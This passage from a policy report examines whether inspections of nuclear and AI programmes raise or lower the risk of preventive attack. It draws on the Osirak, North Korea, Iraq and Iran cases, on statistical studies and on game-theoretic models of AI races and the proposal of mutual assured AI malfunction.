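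Israel's 1981 raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that it had one clear benefit for Israel, because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But Iraq then pursued a bomb by enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, it left some untouched because it didn't know they existed or where they were. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam try harder to get one.

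### When inspectors sound the alarm

North Korea comes closer than Osirak or Lop Nor to being a case in which inspectors revealed a violation. In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and asked for wider powers to investigate. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. By 1994 the United States was considering an attack. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it" (quoted in Fuhrmann).

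The two governments instead reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, which held for some years. The inspectors' findings first made war more likely, by giving the United States evidence of a danger. They also led to negotiations before North Korea had tested a bomb, when there was still a programme to freeze. The case supports the exposure effect, but suggests that a state which learns of a danger early has more time to try something other than an attack.

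### Iraq, where a clean report failed

Iraq had clashed with inspectors throughout the 1990s. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, according to Fuhrmann. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign, and didn't return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

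On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the separate search for chemical and biological weapons, still had unanswered questions and asked for months more. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

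One explanation is that American leaders didn't believe the inspectors. The IAEA had missed much of Iraq's secret programme before 1991, so a clean report could be a missed detection. In August 2002, before inspectors had returned, Vice President Dick Cheney said their return would provide "no assurance whatsoever" of Iraqi compliance. A government that reasons like this is close to the worse equilibrium in the worked example, in which a state strikes regardless of what the inspectors find. Saddam had contributed to the doubt. He later told an American interrogator that he hadn't fully cleared himself because he feared Iran more than the United States and didn't want to look weak to Iran.

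Another explanation is that the United States wanted to remove Saddam for several reasons, and weapons were the one that could win the most support. On this view, better inspections would have made the war harder to justify but might not have prevented it. Both explanations can be partly true, because officials who wanted to remove Saddam had less reason to believe good news about him. France and Germany, which opposed the war, treated the inspectors' progress as a reason to wait, but the same findings had little effect on the United States, which was preparing to attack.

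### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because this exposure had brought international scrutiny and pressure. If they were right, the exposure led Iran to stop the work most directly aimed at a bomb. The exposure didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium, which can be used in power plants at low enrichment and in bombs at high enrichment.

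The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers, including the United States, limited Iran's uranium enrichment. For 15 years, it capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb, and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, all of its oldest model. American officials calculated that these limits would lengthen Iran's *breakout time*, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Iran would then need more time to build the bomb itself.

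The limits and the inspections depended on each other. Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant, and the IAEA monitored centrifuge production and the supply of uranium ore, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to build a secret plant. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, the deal gave Iran at most 24 days to let inspectors in. That delay would have been dangerous if Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a fortnight, but it mattered much less when Iran needed a year.

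The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. As with Osirak, evidence that a state was complying at the time did not remove fears about what it might do later.

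Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and cut back monitoring in 2021. According to International Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that Iran's refusal to give access to monitoring equipment was eroding the agency's "continuity of knowledge". This is an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment have been. Without it, inspectors can use cameras and visits to see what is at a site today, but they may be unable to tell whether something went missing during the gap in the record.

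By late 2024 Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024). Building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would probably have taken from several months to more than a year. The IAEA could still see the declared plants, so Iran's rivals knew fairly well how much uranium it was enriching. They knew less about whether anyone was working on a bomb.

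### June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA sent its members two reports on Iran. One put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 409 kilograms, roughly 50% more than three months earlier. The other concluded that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work with undeclared material at three sites, as part of a structured programme that ended in the early 2000s. It found no credible sign that such a programme still existed.

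On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began its attack that day and prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Israeli and US strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

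The inspectors' findings probably did not cause the war, even though Israel attacked only a day after the board's decision. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, did cite Iran's growing uranium stock, and the IAEA was the main public source for its size. By the agency's usual yardstick, Iran held enough uranium enriched to 60% for about ten bombs, if enriched further. But Iran's breakout time had been very short for many months before the May reports, and the secret work they described was more than 20 years old. The reports contained little that would have changed the mind of a government that had been willing to wait until then.

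Netanyahu also said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first set the attack for April 2025, which suggests an earlier decision. By then Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, which made an attack easier. Trump's two-month deadline for nuclear talks had also just run out when Israel attacked, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on 15 June. These events explain the timing at least as well as the inspectors' findings do.

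Iranian officials said that Grossi had produced a biased report, that European governments and the United States had turned it into a resolution, and that Israel had then used the resolution as a pretext for the war. The board's decision made the attack easier to defend in public, but Israel might have attacked without it. Grossi himself said within days that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

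Israel said it was acting because it had separate intelligence that Iran had recently taken steps towards a weapon. US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Inspectors had access mainly to enrichment plants, so they could not determine whether Iran was working on a weapon.

The IAEA's measurements probably contributed to the attack by showing Israel and the United States, over several years, how far Iran had moved beyond the 2015 limits. The argument that the May reports triggered the attack is weak. The inspections did confirm a danger, as the exposure effect requires, but the danger had grown after the United States left an agreement whose limits Iran had been observing. Without the inspections, Israel might have been just as alarmed if it had known only that Iran was enriching an unknown amount of uranium.

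### What the strikes did to inspection

The attacks damaged the plants and left inspectors knowing less about Iran's programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 because of the danger, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. By November, Grossi told the board, they had returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked (IAEA, 2025), but Iran kept them out of the damaged ones.

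A second war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the outset, and hit nuclear facilities again, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. By then, inspectors had been unable to account for Iran's most dangerous material for eight months. Losing sight of Iran's programme did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking again, but the sequence does not prove that the inspectors' absence led to the war, since both countries had other quarrels with Iran.

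In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and inspectors could visit one site, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The missing material includes about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, the IAEA's estimate for the day the first attack began. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Libnanews rightly notes that these gaps in knowledge aren't evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

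Each side blames the other for the gap. Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November board meeting and said no technical obstacle prevented a return. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would admit inspectors to the damaged sites only once the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met.

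The attackers therefore know less about Iran's stock of enriched uranium than they did on 12 June 2025. They have delayed Iran's ability to enrich, but they may have to judge any new suspicion without the measurements they had before. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI programme would face a similar trade-off if the rival had been admitting inspectors and then expelled them.

### What statistical studies found

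In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. "Seriously considered" included plans that leaders authorised and then abandoned, requests to another country for help with an attack, and private arguments for one by leaders or cabinet-level officials. They then tested which features of the attacker and target predicted these events.

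The strong predictors were past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target and differing foreign policy interests. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they reran the analysis by Fuhrmann and Kreps with the original data and code. The positive sign is fairly secure, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. A rerun on the same data cannot show whether the pattern would hold for new cases.

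Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann himself reports that military costs helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and that Indian officials decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation. This may be partly because the study counts planning an attack and carrying one out as the same outcome, so it could easily miss a cost that stops leaders at the last moment.

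In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied. They had found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought in several wars, and Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites the following year. This sequence fits their finding that governments act on a suspected programme mainly when they already regard its owner as an enemy, though one case cannot confirm it.

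Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a state's nuclear weapons programme gives other states a reason to settle their grievances with it, by force if necessary, before the programme is complete. They report that their comparison of many countries supports this. The exposure effect depends on an incentive like this, because a report that a rival is close to a bomb can prompt an attack only if that closeness makes leaders more willing to fight.

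The strongest statistical evidence that being able to see a rival promotes peace comes from satellites. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) measured how often pairs of states entered military disputes that caused many deaths, using data from 1950 to 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In a Lowy Institute article, Early and Gartzke say the result holds after allowing for military and economic power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

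The proposed explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. A country can't easily hide an army from them and knows that others are watching, so it has less hope of a quick victory. Its rival then has less reason to attack first out of fear. Unlike an ordinary spy, a satellite also keeps working after the target learns about it, so the two sides can bargain over facts that each knows the other has.

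However, states did not acquire satellites at random. The first two to have them, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had nuclear weapons and unusually strong reasons to avoid a major war. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but may not remove it. Visibility has also failed to prevent some very large attacks. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority that satellites had exposed the Russian build-up but could not reveal why Vladimir Putin had ordered it. *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming* describes how commercial satellite images similarly let the public watch American forces gather before the 2026 attack on Iran.

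The findings on satellites and nuclear programmes are compatible, because watching a rival's army weakens the pre-emptive motive to attack, while watching its nuclear programme can strengthen the preventive motive. The preventive motive matters more in a race to superintelligence, so a government should be cautious about expecting data centre inspections to have the same peaceful effect as satellites.

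### Gaps in the historical record

Almost all the targets lacked nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps limited their study to such states, but a race to superintelligence would probably involve at least two nuclear powers. Governments have occasionally considered attacking nuclear facilities in a nuclear-armed state. The Soviet Union considered it during its border crisis with China in 1969. In the only actual attempt Fuhrmann describes, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed, during a war that had already begun.

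The cases are also very few, and several involve the same countries. Israel carried out or joined most of the peacetime strikes, so a pattern in the data may partly reflect Israel's history and its leaders' views. The evidence on attacks that governments considered but did not carry out is uneven. Historians know a lot about American deliberations over China because the United States later declassified many of the papers. More secretive governments may have come just as close to attacking and left no public record.

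Wars that verification prevented are even harder to count. When the deterrence effect works, inspectors find nothing, and a rival that would have attacked has no reason to say so. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The United States declined. Western governments pressured South Africa instead, and it did not carry out the test. Nobody can say whether the Soviet Union would have attacked alone if South Africa had gone ahead.

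## What do models of an AI race say about information?

The weapons in the historical cases were dangerous because someone might use them. Superintelligence might also cause a disaster by accident, and most formal models of an AI race are about that danger. Competitors in these models choose how carefully to build, but they don't attack each other. The winner may have taken so few precautions that its AI harms everyone. Some of these models are relevant to verification because they compare a race in which competitors can see each other's progress with one in which they can't.

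### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

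Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Ability matters less when μ is small, because a reckless team can then easily overtake a more capable one.

The paper compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own (private information). In the third, every team knows every team's (public information). An inspection regime would move a race from the second situation towards the third.

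When two teams race with e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway cancels the gain. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

With private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A capable team will probably win, so it can be careful, while a weak team has to take risks. The more capable team still wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. The overall risk is 33%.

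With public information, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead. The second team can catch up by choosing a safety level 0.2 below the leader's. Since it gets nothing if the leader succeeds, it will do so as long as it has any safety left to give up. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team could match it only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is 42%.

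Public information is more dangerous here because two teams are close in capability much more often than they are both weak. The winner's safety is below 0.2 in 19% of races with public information and 4% with private information.

This result depends on the numbers. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
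|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the bottom row, public information is safer than private. A team that can't see its rival's capability takes at most two-thirds of full precautions, even at the highest possible capability, while a team that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead takes full precautions, because a less hostile rival will not give up all of its own to catch up.

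Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more of their knowledge when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and otherwise keep it to themselves. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. If governments expect the loser of a race to superintelligence to be permanently at the winner's mercy, their enmity is close to e = 1, where public information never lowers the risk in the two-team model.

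### How much a small lead matters

The team with the higher score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Real research is less predictable, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. Their model has two states building a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. Each state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

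exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 in performance gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 2, 95% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 10. As m increases without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

In these models, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In a plotted example with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information makes the race safer when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

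In a highly decisive race, two states that can see each other end up with almost equal performance, so a small cut in safety greatly changes the odds of winning. If the race becomes less decisive and luck matters more, the same cut gains much less, and both states quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other usually end up further apart, where a small cut matters less to begin with, so they respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness.

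An intelligence explosion would make a race highly decisive, and in this model openness about capability could then add to the danger. But nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and superintelligence could fit either case.

They also suggest that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it greatly increased spending. If an AI race followed this pattern, the same inspections could make it safer at the start but more dangerous near the end.

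The paper illustrates its predictions with four cases. During the missile gap, American officials wrongly thought they were far behind, and they raced. After Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, the United States sped up its satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided a race. Most states that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

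These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and the missile case fits only partly. In the model, a state that knows it is far ahead competes less, but the American build-up continued after officials learned that the missile gap didn't exist.

In both models, inspectors in effect report only on capability, so neither state can see how careful its rival is being. This omission matters if the losing state's work can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for that, each state takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. In the version with no information and enmity of 0.9, safety falls by up to 45% if both states' precautions count equally. An agreement that let inspectors check precautions might reduce this problem, but these papers don't model that kind of inspection.

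### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of an enormous shared catastrophe would not make rivals wait. The paper assumes an AGI with abilities far beyond human ones, which is close to superintelligence. The "preemption" in its title means early, unsafe deployment.

Two identical states can each deploy. The model has five main quantities:

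- V is the value of a working AGI.
- I is the investment cost, which only the state that deploys first pays.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.
- D is the loss that each state suffers if the AGI is not safe.
- S is the share of V that goes to the state that did not deploy.

The state that deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. Both expressions contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D. When a state compares going first with going second, this loss cancels out, and going first is better whenever V is above

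I ÷ [π(1 − 2S)].

D does not appear in this threshold. It does appear in the value of V at which deploying first breaks even. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), that value is

[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π.

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With I = 1, π = 0.5, D = 10 and S = 0, the thresholds are 2 and 12. Suppose V is 6. A state expects to lose 3 if it deploys first and 5 if its rival does, so it deploys. Raising D to 100 moves the break-even point from 12 to 102 but leaves the first threshold at 2, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger.

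The break-even point counts only the deploying state's own losses. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 22.

Sharing the prize raises the first threshold. If S is 30%, it rises from 2 to 5. But the state that deploys first then keeps less of the prize, so its break-even point also rises, to about 17. In this example, the suicide region shrinks below its original size only once S passes 40%, and it disappears at about 45%.

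States may also disagree about who is more careful. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. With the same I and D, and S = 0, the first threshold drops from 2 to zero. Each state would deploy even an AGI worth almost nothing, to stop the other from deploying one it considers more dangerous. In this case, a larger D makes states deploy sooner. Inspections would return the threshold to 2 if they showed that the rival was equally careful, but would not help if they confirmed that it was less careful.

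The catastrophe cancels out only because each state takes it for granted that someone is about to deploy, which is a strong assumption. Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 3.

### What perfect monitoring would do

Tan argues that under perfect monitoring, the leading state would have no need to hurry while its rival was far from being able to deploy. It could wait until deployment was worthwhile for its own sake, which in the example means waiting until V reached 12 instead of 2. But once a lagging state saw that its rival was close to deploying, it might rush out its own unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

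Tan makes both predictions in the paper's discussion and does not derive them from the model. The model has no inspectors or reports, and neither state has beliefs to revise. Testing the predictions would require solving a game that specifies each state's initial beliefs about the other's progress and how monitoring changes them.

The prediction of calm follows fairly easily from the payoffs. A state that knows nobody else can deploy compares deploying with doing nothing, so the full harm of a catastrophe counts against deploying.

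It is less certain that a laggard would sprint. A laggard can rush only if it has something to deploy, and the model has no laggard because its two states are identical. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a leader and a laggard, and finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Highly hostile rivals may behave more as Tan expects. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by Stafford and co-authors, a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

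### When shared risk supports cooperation

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, finds that a large enough shared risk can hold both states back. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one will build AGI first. That country gets a larger prize than the other. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance, x, of building AGI first, where x is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the added danger.

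Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2, x is 25% and c is 3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and accelerating if the rival accelerates. Both outcomes are stable, but both countries prefer the one in which neither accelerates. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*.

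With c at 1, accelerating against a rival that holds back would yield 7 instead of 5, and each country would accelerate whatever the other did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Cooperation can be stable only if c is larger than (0.5 − x) times the difference between the prizes, a product that equals 2 here.

The disagreement with Tan arises from the difference between the table's two columns. In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, a country incurs c whatever it does. Raising c by 10 therefore lowers both numbers by 10, and accelerating is still better, which is Tan's cancellation effect. In the left-hand column, where the rival doesn't accelerate, a country incurs c only if it accelerates, so a larger c is a reason to hold back. Tan explains the difference similarly, saying that the RAND model covers the choice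 before a race begins, while his own starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given.

A government has to judge whether its rival might hold back, and verification could help. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have complete information, and they argue for verification in prose rather than in the model. But their payoffs show how much trust cooperation would need. In the example, holding back is better if the chance that the rival is accelerating is below 1 − 2/c. If c is 3, the limit is one-third. A government that put the chance at 50% would then accelerate, but convincing evidence of the rival's restraint would change its decision. If c is 10, the limit is 80%, and the two countries could cooperate despite a good deal of suspicion. If c is 1, no evidence of restraint would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

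In a single choice of this kind, verification therefore matters most when the shared danger is large enough that both countries want restraint but too small to outweigh their mistrust. The two countries also have to agree that the danger is large. Inspectors can show that a rival is complying by counting chips in a data centre, but they cannot make the two governments agree on how dangerous AGI is.

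The RAND report also models countries that repeatedly choose whether to accelerate until one of them builds AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, provided it can detect the breach. With this threat, even countries in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the interim benefits of mutual restraint are high enough. The model holds the chance of AGI arriving fixed. If that chance rose over time, the threat of later punishment would weaken as AGI got closer, which gives some support to Tan's expectation of trouble at the end. The title of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) raises the same problem, and its subtitle proposes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

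### If a state could attack instead

In the first two models, when one state is visibly far ahead, it builds safely and the other gives up. Both papers treat this as a good result because there is no disaster, but it may be the outcome most likely to provoke a strike. With enmity of 0.9, the loser gets 0.1, while success is worth 1 to the winner. If the loser could strike, and a strike were worth 0.5 to it, it would rather strike than give up.

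At any margin, the laggard would prefer a strike worth 0.5, because it never gets more than 0.1 in a fully decisive race with public information. The leader's preference depends on the margin. If it is 0.2 ahead, it has to cut its safety so far that it can expect only about 0.22, so it would also prefer to strike. If it is 0.9 ahead, it can expect 1 without striking. Showing both states that the gap is wide can therefore remove the leader's reason to attack, but not the laggard's.

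Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of their model, but they cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme. In that model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. Inspectors' estimates of when a rival will finish may therefore matter more than confirmation that it has a programme.

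Tan's cancellation effect doesn't apply to a strike. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state survives if it doesn't attack but risks retaliation if it does. The loss from catastrophe, D, then falls only on the state that attacks, so a larger D makes a state less willing to attack.

A preventive strike on an AI programme fits neither case exactly. In the example, a state expects to lose 5 if its rival deploys. It can't avoid that loss by deploying first, but it could by stopping the rival. A strike that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile if the attacker lost less than 5 by striking, or less than 50 if D were 100, provided that it didn't then deploy an equally unsafe system itself. Fear of an AI disaster doesn't affect when a state in Tan's model deploys, but it would make the same state more willing to attack. The likely damage from retaliation would make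 it less willing.

This also changes what the predicted sprint might look like. A lagging state that learns its rival is close could deploy early, strike, or do both. If its own system is years from working, it could only strike.

The RAND model is harder to apply, because its two countries are identical and neither is declining relative to the other. War is only one of the dangers that c covers, alongside misuse and loss of control, and neither government chooses it. The result that large shared risks support restraint is therefore weak evidence about a government that thinks it can remove the risk by force.

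*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) directly models attacks between the United States and China. It starts with a single-round game in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, can create conditions for cooperation, as in the RAND prisoner's dilemma model.

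## Without verification, would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect real governments to favour sabotage, as the two countries do in Root's single-round game, but they are more hopeful about what would follow. They argue that no state would bid for AI dominance if every state knew its rivals would sabotage the attempt. This condition, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could begin without a treaty or inspectors, so each state would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to judge its rivals.

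### From spying to attack

A rival's project could ruin a state if it succeeds and gives the rival power over everyone else, or if its builders lose control of an AI that then harms every country. A government therefore has a reason to interfere whether it thinks its rival is competent or reckless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help. An American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia, because nothing would make the United States keep it afterwards.

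The attacker would escalate in steps, from spying to covert tampering, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival several chances to back down, and a mild measure may be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to become the default because they think states already have the motive and the means. To train a leading model, developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax security at most AI laboratories and to AI chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so they could act without waiting for their leaders to adopt a theory about superintelligence.

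Hendrycks and colleagues still ask for transparency into data centres, because a state would otherwise have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether an attack was justified. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They also want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would attack, and to avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a race. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the arrangement as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. So even the proposal's defenders don't claim that sabotage without verification would keep the peace indefinitely.

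### Acting before the project succeeds

MAIM takes its name from Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They argue that an AI project has no equivalent of a launch, that rivals may not see the project, and that it might survive their sabotage.

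Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this list is irrelevant because, under MAIM, a state would sabotage a project before it succeeded rather than retaliate afterwards. They compare this to US attempts to stop Iran's nuclear development. (They call it preemption, though in this report's terms it is usually preventive.) The saboteur doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. The threat also doesn't depend on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a state that expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason not to start. Earlier advocacy was less clear that MAIM is not a threat to retaliate. The TIME opinion article presenting the proposal, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, warns that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation".

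The reply answers the objections about retaliation, but it makes good information more important. A government can deter a nuclear attack while knowing almost nothing about a rival's plans, because it only has to notice that the attack has happened. But to sabotage a superintelligence project, it has to find the project, recognise the danger and act while the project can still be disrupted. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is named after this difficulty.

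The comparison with Iran is also less encouraging than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, since the attacks of June 2025 deprived the attackers of the inspectors' measurements and a second war followed. A state that successfully sabotages a rival's project may have to do so again, knowing less about the project each time.

### Where states would draw the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, has compared the proposal with standard theories of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the *red line*, the act that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to detect a crossing and explain the line clearly. The other four concern the threat. The deterring state must have the means and the will to carry it out,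 the rival must stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and the rival's leaders must weigh losses against gains.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. He expects a recursion to take months and rivals to be able to notice it. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Ordinary work also leads up to a recursion gradually. A company that builds a better programming model has probably built a better AI researcher too, whether or not it meant to, and there is no obvious point at which to intervene as the benefit to research grows. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do and often find ways to improve it after training, and a foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance.

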